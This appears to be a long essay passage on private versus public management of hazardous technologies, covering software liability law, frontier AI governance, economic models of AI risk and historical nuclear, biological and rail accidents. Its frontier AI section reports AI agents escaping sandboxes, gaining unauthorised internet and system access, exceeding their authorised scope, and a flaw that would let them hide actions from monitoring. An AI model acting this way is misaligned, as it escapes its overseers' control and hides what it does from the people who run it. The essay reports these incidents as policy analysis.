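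Software companies can distribute fixes quickly. In May 2017, when a North Korean worm called WannaCry used the EternalBlue exploit to disable computers in British hospitals, Microsoft released a fix for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting three years earlier, even though it had no contractual duty to most XP users. But a fix works only if somebody installs it, and many companies hit by NotPetya the following month still hadn't patched their computers. AI tools have since shortened the time attackers need to exploit a flaw.

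Companies also pay outsiders rewards, known as bug bounties, for reporting flaws. Google paid nearly $12 million in bounties in 2024. Bounties let researchers sell flaws legally, but companies must compete with brokers who sell flaws to governments. In 2024 one broker offered up to $7 million for a method of breaking into iPhones, while Apple's highest standard reward was $1 million. Apple raised it to $2 million in 2025.

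Private resilience is weakest for widely used free software that no firm owns. In 2014 researchers discovered a serious flaw, Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, which protected a large share of secure websites. The project had one full-time developer and had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Large technology companies then agreed to fund it. Any of them could have done so earlier for a trivial sum, but each could leave the expense to the others.

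### Making software companies liable

The European Union is trying to change these incentives with two laws. Anderson noted in *Security Economics*, a 2012 history, that the field had already influenced EU policy on cybercrime. Under one of the laws, the revised Product Liability Directive, software counts as a product, and its maker must compensate people harmed by a defect even if they can't prove carelessness. Inadequate security or failure to provide a necessary security update can count as a defect. A licence can't remove this liability. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and, in difficult cases, can presume that a product was defective.

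EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law, and it applies only to products put on the market after that date, so claims will take years to reach the courts. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to personal property and the loss of personal data. Maersk couldn't have used it to recover its losses from NotPetya, nor could Delta or its stranded passengers have used it after the CrowdStrike failure. Most of the harm in both events was lost business, which remains a matter for contracts and insurance.

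The Cyber Resilience Act sets rules in advance instead. It covers nearly all software and connected devices that companies sell in the EU. Manufacturers must design them securely, sell them without known exploitable flaws, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. A company that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

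The minimum period for updates addresses one of the problems Anderson described, because buyers will no longer have to guess how long a manufacturer will support a product. Manufacturers can assess most ordinary products themselves. For many of the riskier ones, they choose and pay an outside assessor, so Anderson's criticism of paid evaluators still applies. Regulators can inspect products and impose fines, but they will need enough skilled staff to catch companies that assess their own products too leniently.

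Stricter liability could also harm useful software, because a volunteer who gives away code can't afford to insure it. Both laws therefore exempt free software developed outside any business, but a company that builds such code into a product is liable for it. This puts the cost on companies, which can pay, and gives them a reason to support projects like OpenSSL. In the United States, the Biden administration proposed in 2023 to make software companies liable for careless security, but Congress has not passed such a law.

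## Frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The best known are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and China has several more. Private investors pay for most of the work, and hundreds of millions of people use the systems. In 2026, several companies' AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, accessed external computer systems without permission during tests.

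It is too early to judge this industry by its results. American nuclear reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years, while AI agents capable of serious damage are very new. Experts also disagree about the worst case. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Most of the researchers they invited didn't reply, and the answers varied with the wording of the question. Even so, aircraft engineers probably would not give a similar answer about aircraft.

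### What people have gained so far

Use is the easiest benefit to measure. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, reported in 2025 that about 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and that most of their messages were unrelated to work. These users presumably find ChatGPT worth their time. But Brynjolfsson and Collis's experiments suggest that the typical American would accept far less money to give up chatbots than to give up search engines.

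Studies of AI's effect on productivity have had mixed results. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15% more problems an hour. Novices gained the most, and the best workers gained little. In 2025 the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a good reason to distrust surveys in which users say AI helps them.

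Finishing a task faster doesn't always produce more of what customers want. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and the company lets anyone look them up for free. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

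These benefits justify developing AI at some speed, but they don't show that the current speed is right. If a safety measure delays a useful model by three months, the public loses three months of that model's benefits but still gets the rest.

### When safety was expensive

Anthropic used to promise that it would stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell short, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A respectable argument for this change is that if one careful company stops and its rivals don't, customers will move to the rivals and a less careful company will take the lead. But every company can make the same argument about every other. A promise that lapses when the race is close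 also gives no protection when people are most tempted to cut corners. DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs had a similar weakness, since DuPont alone decided when its conditions had been met.

OpenAI has twice paused training of its most capable models. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which engineers run it. In September, OpenAI halted training again after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's statement that this second pause lasted 11 days.

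OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents succeeded in several ways, moving between machines and reaching the live internet, and the company fixed the weaknesses before restarting on 1 October. The agents also helped outsiders by finding a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Brotli's programmers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising it was dangerous, but hadn't released a new version.

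Both pauses were voluntary, but both followed an incident. They were also short compared with the 20 months for which American authorities grounded the 737 MAX. Those authorities decided when the plane was safe to fly, whereas OpenAI decided for itself when it was ready to resume.

The better example of restraint is a product that OpenAI held back before release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the company had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This cost OpenAI sales, but ordinary commercial pressure also favoured the decision, since few businesses would pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions on their own computers.

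Outsiders could check only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, two safety organisations, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It has been more candid than FirstEnergy was at Davis-Besse, but the count comes from OpenAI's own review of its records.

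Some executives now say that they can't slow down alone. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Commons problems usually look like this. One company can let in evaluators without much disadvantage, but slowing down makes sense for each company only if the others do it too. Competitors who agree to produce less may also break antitrust law, so an industry-wide slowdown would probably need a government.

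### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Status | Main demands on the companies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding; fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Begins 1 January 2027 | Broadly similar to California's |
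| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Incident reports, independent audits, obedience to emergency federal orders |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in Congress | No release of superintelligence; a pause until a new agency exists |

The European rules are the most demanding. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that they are strictest for models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $40 billion earns in about 13 minutes.

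The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). President Biden's 2023 order required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls the order the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the accord he and six technology companies signed in September 2026 has no legal force.

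The Trump administration has also tried to weaken state laws. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law in May, before any court had ruled on suits from the department and xAI. A privacy group says the new version lacks many of the original safety and testing requirements.

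Congress may now move in the other direction. The FRONTIER Act would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted from the bill in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The original text would have stopped states from adding their own requirements in areas such as audits and incident reports. After Democrats won both houses in November, the bill's Democratic sponsor began rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Trump could also veto the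 final bill.

A court might find an AI company negligent for ignoring a published voluntary safety standard, even if its competitors ignored it too. Kierans and colleagues point to a similar 1932 case in which American judges held a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio, even though most tugs had none, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could save. But a victim would have to show what went wrong, and the company holds most of the records.

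### Two economic models of how fast to go

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) study a technology that makes many sectors more productive but may be dangerous. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that adopted it can't go back to the old technology. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology is dangerous, but people learn over time. Suppose they initially think there is a 50% chance that it is, and that a dangerous technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, they would put the chance that it is dangerous at 26%.

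It is best to adopt a hazardous technology slowly at first and faster later, beginning where mistakes do little damage. Companies adopt it too fast because they pay for only part of the damage. A uniform tax on using the technology helps but generally isn't enough, because the right speed differs between uses such as advertising and power stations.

In the model, faster technical progress can be a reason for slower adoption. This result comes from a version in which damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, so a system that improves quickly also becomes more destructive quickly. It contradicts the common argument that AI is improving too fast for anyone to wait. However, the model is about adoption by users, and some of the danger from AI arises earlier. The agents that escaped in 2026 did so inside the companies that were building or testing them, before any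 customer had adopted them.

Charles Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for growth. In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People can run it for *T* years, then switch it off and keep the gains. They choose *T* to maximise

e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*e^(*gT*))

where *δ* is the yearly risk, *g* the growth rate, *c* today's consumption and *u* the happiness that consumption brings. The first term is the chance of surviving. The best time to stop comes when a year of life is worth *g*/*δ* = 10 times a year's consumption. Jones puts the present figure for Americans at about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money.

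How soon it reaches 10 depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly the happiness from extra money declines as income rises. When *γ* is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of happiness. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when it is 3, a quarter as much.

| *γ* | Years running AI | Final consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
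| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

Economists consider all three values reasonable, yet the acceptable risk of death ranges from one in three to almost zero. Jones's example therefore can't be used to set a limit on how fast AI should be developed. It does show that even enormous growth doesn't automatically justify a small risk of extinction. If AI also cures diseases, even cautious people accept much more risk, because they are then risking lives to save lives rather than to gain money.

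Unlike any company, Jones's decision-maker chooses for everybody and can switch AI off. Extinction would kill a company's owners along with everyone else, so they bear that risk personally, unlike the owners of a lead-additive plant. But if they expect a rival to build the same system anyway, stopping would cost them the profits and hardly reduce their own chance of dying. Neither the company's decision nor Jones's simple example accounts for the future generations who would never be born.

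### Who should build advanced AI?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks no start-up can handle superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. In *The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all human mental work. He considers contracts like Boeing's with the military more likely than outright nationalisation. In one exploratory count, the US government controlled only 28% of important new technologies, so the outcome he predicts would be uncommon but not unheard of.

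Aschenbrenner's best argument is about theft. A trained model is a file, and anyone who copies it has the whole system. If China stole a company's model, the company would lose the lead it had meant to use for safety work. He doubts that any private firm can resist a determined foreign intelligence service without government help. But government projects are vulnerable too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. A government could also protect private data centres without owning them.

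*Situational Awareness* adds that a chief executive shouldn't command something like a nuclear arsenal, and that courts, Congress and the military's own traditions have restrained American power for centuries. But secrecy can remove those restraints. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. *Situational Awareness* also concedes that a government project might not be competent.

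Hastings-Woodhouse lists what such a project would need to be safe, without saying whether anyone should start one. Her list includes risk thresholds that automatically stop work, a board of technical experts with legal power to refuse a new training run, and a protected way for staff to dissent. Emergency messages also need to reach leaders quickly. A system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 cut the time for urgent warnings to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Most of these safeguards would work equally well in a private company. The exception is the board's legal power, which would need Congress in either case. Someone who wants careful AI development could therefore campaign for these safeguards now without taking a position on ownership.

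Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several. Merging the Western companies would stop them racing one another, but it might frighten China into going faster. One project would have fewer systems to guard but would be a more attractive target. Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate too much power. Rival companies can detect and expose one another's misconduct, and they have to sell their best systems to stay in business. A single project could keep its best systems to itself, which would make a coup easier. Any checks written into its charter would last only as long as the people in charge respected them.

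Forethought's argument is weakest in its view of the alternative. Forethought assumes that governments could fairly easily regulate the worst effects of racing, but two years after its note, the United States has no federal law that does so. Forethought also hopes that companies will compete on safety, but acknowledges that this works only if customers can tell which systems are safer. Software buyers mostly can't tell which products are safer, and AI agents are harder to inspect than ordinary software.

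The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes an arrangement closer to the present one, in which one or more companies would build AGI under government safety rules. People and governments worldwide would buy shares, and the host government would promise not to seize the company or single it out for special taxes. A rival power that owned part of the winning company would have less reason to race or attack. The plan also relies on existing property law instead of a new treaty, which might take decades.

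Bostrom also argues that this is fairer than a national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. For share ownership worldwide, it is about 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, because 95.8% of the world's people would own none of it. But spreading the profits doesn't necessarily spread control. Bostrom's illustration includes founders' shares with 1,000 votes each, although he would prefer control to be spread widely too. His plan also leaves safety to regulators and gives many of the world's richest people and governments a financial reason to oppose an expensive pause.

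Investors make the most straightforward case for private development. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, cites Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep little of the value they create, and argues that slowing AI will cost lives. In an earlier essay, he urged governments to let large companies, start-ups and open-source projects build AI as fast as they can, and to counter misuse with better defences. Competition does lower prices and widen access, but Nordhaus's estimate covers only the benefits of an innovation, and a company may bear an equally small share of the harm its accidents cause.

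People who support private development of AI don't always support private control of it. In early 2026 Anthropic was resisting some of the US government's demands for military access to its models. a16z's *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* responds with a hypothetical in which a private weapons company builds the atomic bomb and offers it to President Truman with a switch that disarms it over cities. The essay argues that anyone who objects to government control must explain why somebody else deserves that power. This is a fair challenge to a company that compares its product to a nuclear weapon. The comparison with the bomb fits less well when several companies sell similar systems, because a government refused by one can buy from another.

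The physicist Anthony Aguirre rejects all of these plans. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* he argues that no existing institution could be trusted to build AGI without inviting an immediate attack, because rivals would see an uncontrolled system as a threat to everyone and a controlled one as a threat to themselves. His conclusion follows if governments come to believe, in time to act, that AGI would give its owner decisive power, but neither the belief nor its timing is certain. He prefers an agreement to stop, which would also have to survive suspicions of cheating.

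### How far the historical comparisons go

People on every side of this argument appeal to nuclear history. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it for AI and found that critics of the comparison make many good points, including that AI is useful across the whole economy, that private companies lead its development, and that software is harder to inspect than uranium. She argues that the comparison is still valuable, partly because it shows what to avoid. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused because the plan seemed designed to preserve America's lead. China could see a proposal to freeze AI development today in much the same way.

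A study by Stafford and colleagues combines models of arms races and patent races. In the combined model, investment in safety can increase the total risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner, and closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. If this is right, publishing safety research won't be enough while several companies are nearly level.

Vermeer also compares AI with genetic engineering and encryption. In the 1970s biologists stopped certain experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until about 140 scientists, lawyers, officials and journalists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on restrictions. Universities and companies everywhere observed the pause. This is the best precedent for a voluntary slowdown in AI, but it involved a small group of researchers who broadly agreed about the danger, and few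 of them had products on sale. Scientists agreed less when some later called for a pause on editing the genes of human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had edited embryos anyway, and other researchers had known of his work without stopping him.

Four features of the earlier industries help to show where AI fits.

**Traceability.** An AI agent that breaks into a computer leaves records, so investigators can often find the cause, as they can after a plane crash. But the developer usually holds those records, whereas crash investigators have legal power to take the flight recorder. Other harms, such as a general rise in fraud, would be as hard to trace to a company as the harms from leaded petrol were.

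CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed millions of computers within 78 minutes, and a misbehaving AI agent could do damage just as quickly. Companies also replace their models every few months, so one version's clean safety record is weak evidence that the next will be safe. Aviation, by contrast, became safer through decades of flights on designs that changed slowly.

**Physical bottlenecks.** Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Controlling chips might therefore work like controlling uranium. According to Hatz, supporters of this idea admit that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that nobody who has a copy of a model needs to repeat its training. Chinese developers have also got around the controls by renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, a loophole that the US Commerce Department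 issued a rule to address in November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, the closest precedent is encryption software, which Vermeer says the American government tried and failed to contain.

AI might help someone start an engineered pandemic, which could reach every country, whereas a reactor accident can ruin a region. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion could pay about 6% of that. Unlike the utilities that founded INPO, AI companies compete for customers, and they have no shared fund like the Price-Anderson pool to compensate victims.

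## Similar hazards in government hands

Taking a dangerous technology away from private firms makes people safer only if governments handle it better. Some earlier cases give reasons to doubt that they do. NASA pressed its contractor to launch Challenger, several governments left debris in orbit, and the NSA kept quiet about the Windows flaw that NotPetya later exploited. Governments have also had much worse accidents at sites not run for profit. But the US Navy has run reactors for seventy years without a reactor accident.

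### Chernobyl

The Soviet state designed, built, ran and regulated the nuclear power station at Chernobyl, in Ukraine. On 26 April 1986 one of its four reactors exploded during a test. About 30 people died within months, and around 350,000 eventually had to leave their homes. In 2005 a group of UN agencies and the governments of the three worst-affected countries estimated that radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people.

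The operators wanted to find out whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it slowed down after a shutdown. Demand for electricity delayed the test, so the reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours, and xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the fuel. When the operators reduced the power further, it fell almost to nothing. They pulled out nearly all the control rods to get it back to 200 megawatts of heat. They then went ahead with the test, although the plan was to run it at 700 megawatts.

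Two features of the design made this deadly. In most water-cooled reactors, the chain reaction weakens if the water boils away, but in this one, under these conditions, it strengthened because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water. The control rods also had graphite sections at their lower ends. When a fully raised rod came down, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly strengthened the chain reaction there. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in, so when the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, they probably made the surge worse.

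Soviet officials blamed the Chernobyl accident almost entirely on the operators, and in 1986 international experts found this plausible. In *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report for the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, the experts shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design. Some of the supposed violations, such as long operation below 700 megawatts, had broken no rule. The operators did break the limit on withdrawing control rods, and they improvised changes to the test. But they didn't know that the limit affected the reactor's stability. The computer that calculated how close they were to the limit was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce an answer.

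Soviet engineers had known about the rods' effect since 1983, when staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered it. *Reasons and scale of the accident*, Chernobyl NPP's own account, accuses the designers of hiding the reactor's shortcomings from its operators. The plant has an obvious interest in blaming somebody else, and according to the IAEA report, the chief designer had in fact told the other plants about the rods. He promised to change them but didn't, apparently because many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. Staff at Chernobyl didn't know what had caused a 1975 accident in a similar reactor near Leningrad, because the organisations running the plants shared little information.

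Private industry in America failed in much the same way before Three Mile Island, when a manufacturer did not pass on the lesson of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. But Three Mile Island had a strong containment building to protect the public, while the enclosure around Chernobyl's core could withstand the bursting of only about two of its more than 1,600 fuel channels. The Soviet regulator had approved the Chernobyl design although it broke many Soviet standards, and the IAEA report concludes that the regulator was too weak to resist pressure for production.

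Two of the three best-known accidents at power reactors, Three Mile Island and Fukushima, happened at private plants. The third, at the state-run Chernobyl plant, released roughly ten times as much radioactive material as Fukushima. Three accidents are too few to show whether state or private plants have accidents more often.

### Mayak and Windscale

On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid waste exploded at Mayak, a plant in the southern Urals that made plutonium for Soviet bombs. The tank's cooling system had failed and nobody had repaired it, so the waste had dried into an explosive mixture of salts. Fallout spread over as much as 20,000 square kilometres. The authorities moved about 10,000 people away, many of them only after months on contaminated land. The Soviet government did not admit to the explosion until 1989. The plant's normal operation had probably exposed people to higher doses,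 because between 1949 and 1956 it dumped radioactive waste into the Techa, a river from which villagers drank.

In October 1957, less than two weeks after the Mayak explosion, a reactor caught fire at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. Like Mayak, it made material for bombs, and a public body, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, ran it. Neutrons gradually store energy in a reactor's graphite, and the staff periodically released this energy by heating the core. They had no proper manual for the procedure and too few thermometers in the right places. When the core seemed to be cooling too soon, they heated it a second time, and some of the fuel caught fire. The fire burned for about two days before anyone noticed. Workers eventually put it out with water, knowing that this might cause an explosion.

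The government wanted plutonium and tritium quickly for a hydrogen bomb, so engineers had raised output by thinning the metal casing around the fuel and leaving longer gaps between the heating treatments. Filters at the top of the chimneys limited the damage. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on them years earlier, while colleagues mocked them as a folly. Like the height of the Onagawa plant, the filters owed a lot to one man's persistence. Even so, the authorities poured away milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland, and a 2007 study estimated that the fire had caused around 240 cancers.

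Britain had a free press and an elected government, but Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full inquiry report because he feared it would endanger nuclear cooperation with the United States. The public saw it thirty years later. Parliament created a nuclear inspectorate in 1959 but exempted the Atomic Energy Authority's own sites from licensing.

Private companies did little better at the same work, because hiring a company makes little difference if the government wants bombs quickly and keeps the work secret. The American government owned its bomb factories but paid firms to run them and protected them from most liability. In September 1957, a fire at Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant operated by Dow Chemical, released plutonium near Denver, and the public heard little about it for years. A later operator, Rockwell, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes there in 1992 and paid $18.5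 million.

### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in 1994 that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip up to 4 kilometres downwind, and that the leak may have amounted to less than a gram of spores. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the weapons programme, later wrote that a worker had removed a clogged filter and left a note, but nobody copied the note into the logbook, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter.

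The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so it couldn't admit what had happened. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security police took away hospital records. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. An honest warning would probably have saved lives, because some victims fell ill weeks after the leak and antibiotics work best before symptoms begin.

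The managers involved in these Soviet and British accidents had production targets to meet rather than shareholders to enrich, but such targets can discourage a shutdown as effectively as profit does. The organisations either regulated themselves or answered to a regulator that couldn't stop them, and secrecy kept neighbours, doctors and even other operators from learning what they needed to know. A government can also be judgment-proof in effect, because it can decide whether its victims may sue.

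### The US Navy's reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover began the Navy's reactor programme in the late 1940s and ran it for more than thirty years. The first nuclear submarine, Nautilus, went to sea in 1955. The fleet has since accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. (Two nuclear submarines sank in the 1960s, but the Navy does not attribute either loss to a reactor accident.)

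The rule of three puts the Navy's accident risk below about 0.04% per reactor-year. Even at the meltdown rate of American commercial reactors, about 0.02%, the Navy would have had a 25% chance of having no accidents. So the Navy's excellent record doesn't prove that it runs reactors more safely than private utilities do.

Government ownership can't explain the US Navy's success, because other government programmes with small reactors did worse. In 1961 an experimental US Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators, because raising a single control rod too far was enough to cause a runaway reaction. The Soviet navy had several fatal reactor accidents, including a refuelling explosion near Vladivostok in 1985 that killed ten people.

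The programme's organisation is a better explanation. One office is responsible for the reactors from design to disposal, and its director now serves an eight-year term, long enough to have to deal with the results of his decisions. The officers who want a ship at sea can't overrule that office on reactor safety. Rickover personally interviewed officers who wanted to join, and crews train on working reactors. The Navy also has unusually strong reasons to care about safety, because sailors sleep within metres of the reactor and foreign ports could turn its ships away after an accident. Yet the programme keeps its designs secret and largely regulates itself, which is dangerous but doesn't make a disaster inevitable.

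Civilian operators have copied some of the Navy's practices. The first head of INPO, the American nuclear industry's inspection body, had been the first captain of Nautilus, and many plant operators trained in the Navy. Its budget is harder to copy. The Navy can pay for extra training and expensive fuel because Congress wants submarines, while a nuclear power station has to compete with gas-fired plants.

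France has the closest civilian equivalent. Its state-controlled utility built 58 reactors to a few standard designs, and none has melted down. But state control hasn't kept costs low or prevented delays. The next French reactor, at Flamanville, started up about 12 years late, a longer delay than at the privately led Vogtle project.

### Who breaks environmental rules more often?

Disasters and famous successes are poor samples. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2015) compared ordinary public and private facilities subject to the same American laws. Their clean air data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. Their drinking water data covered 4,277 utilities, 89% of them public, from 2010 to 2013. They adjusted for differences such as facility size, past violations and county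 poverty.

| Measure | Increase with public ownership, as reported | Increase implied by the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of clean-air rules in a year | 9% | 15% (in the odds) |
| Serious or persistent breach of clean-air rules | 20% | 28% (in the odds) |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% | 62% |
| Drinking-water monitoring violations | 29% | 73% |

All four results are statistically significant. The columns differ because the study calculates the gap for a typical facility in one state, then divides it by the average for the whole country. The last column compares public facilities with otherwise similar private ones, which is closer to what most readers want to know. The absolute differences are small either way. A public water utility commits about 0.02 more health violations a year than a private one, or one extra every fifty years.

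Regulators also seem gentler with public offenders than with private ones. Public power plants and hospitals that broke clean-air rules were about 20% less likely to pay a fine. Public water utilities were 3 percentage points less likely to face formal action, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute both patterns to politics. A private utility can usually recover the cost of new equipment through its prices, while a public manager may have to persuade elected officials to raise water bills. A fine on a public agency falls on the taxpayers the regulator is trying to protect, and nobody can close a city's only water supply. Public bodies also have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over the effect of its Tellico Dam on an endangered species, then got Congress to exempt the dam.

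The comparison has weaknesses. Governments may be left with the oldest pipes and the poorest customers, and the adjustments account for this only roughly. A monitoring violation often means a late test or report, which may harm nobody. When the researchers included every type of large air polluter, the gap in clean-air compliance was no longer statistically significant. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

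Still, the study is good evidence that public owners don't automatically take more care. They can also cut costs without a profit motive. In 2014 officials in Flint, Michigan, switched the city to river water to save money and failed to treat it against corrosion, so lead from the pipes got into the drinking water.

### British railways before and after privatisation

Britain's government sold its national railway in the mid-1990s. Railtrack, a private company, took over the tracks and signals, and other companies ran the trains. Many people expected safety to suffer. Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, tested this by extending the downward trend in accidents that the state-owned British Rail had achieved since 1967 and comparing it with what happened over the next nine or ten years. The OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), which Evans also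 wrote, gives the figures:

| Type of accident | Expected from British Rail's trend | Actual | Difference, with 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, excluding trespassers | 319 | 209 | −110 ± 51 |
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | 10.8 | 9 | −1.8 ± 10 |
| Fatal collisions with road vehicles | 43.5 | 28 | −15.5 ± 22 |
| All significant train accidents, fatal or not | 1,146 | 915 | −231 ± 108 |

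Every type of accident was rarer than the trend predicted. But collisions and derailments killed more people than predicted, 59 instead of about 40, because one crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 in 1999.

These figures rule out a general collapse in safety. They are much less informative about the crashes that people feared most, because the margin of error in the second row allows for about eight extra fatal accidents. Evans warns that privatisation may not have caused the improvements. Governments generally spent more on safety regulation when they restructured their railways, and British Rail might have improved faster than its past trend if it had not been privatised. He also had no similar railway that stayed in public hands for comparison.

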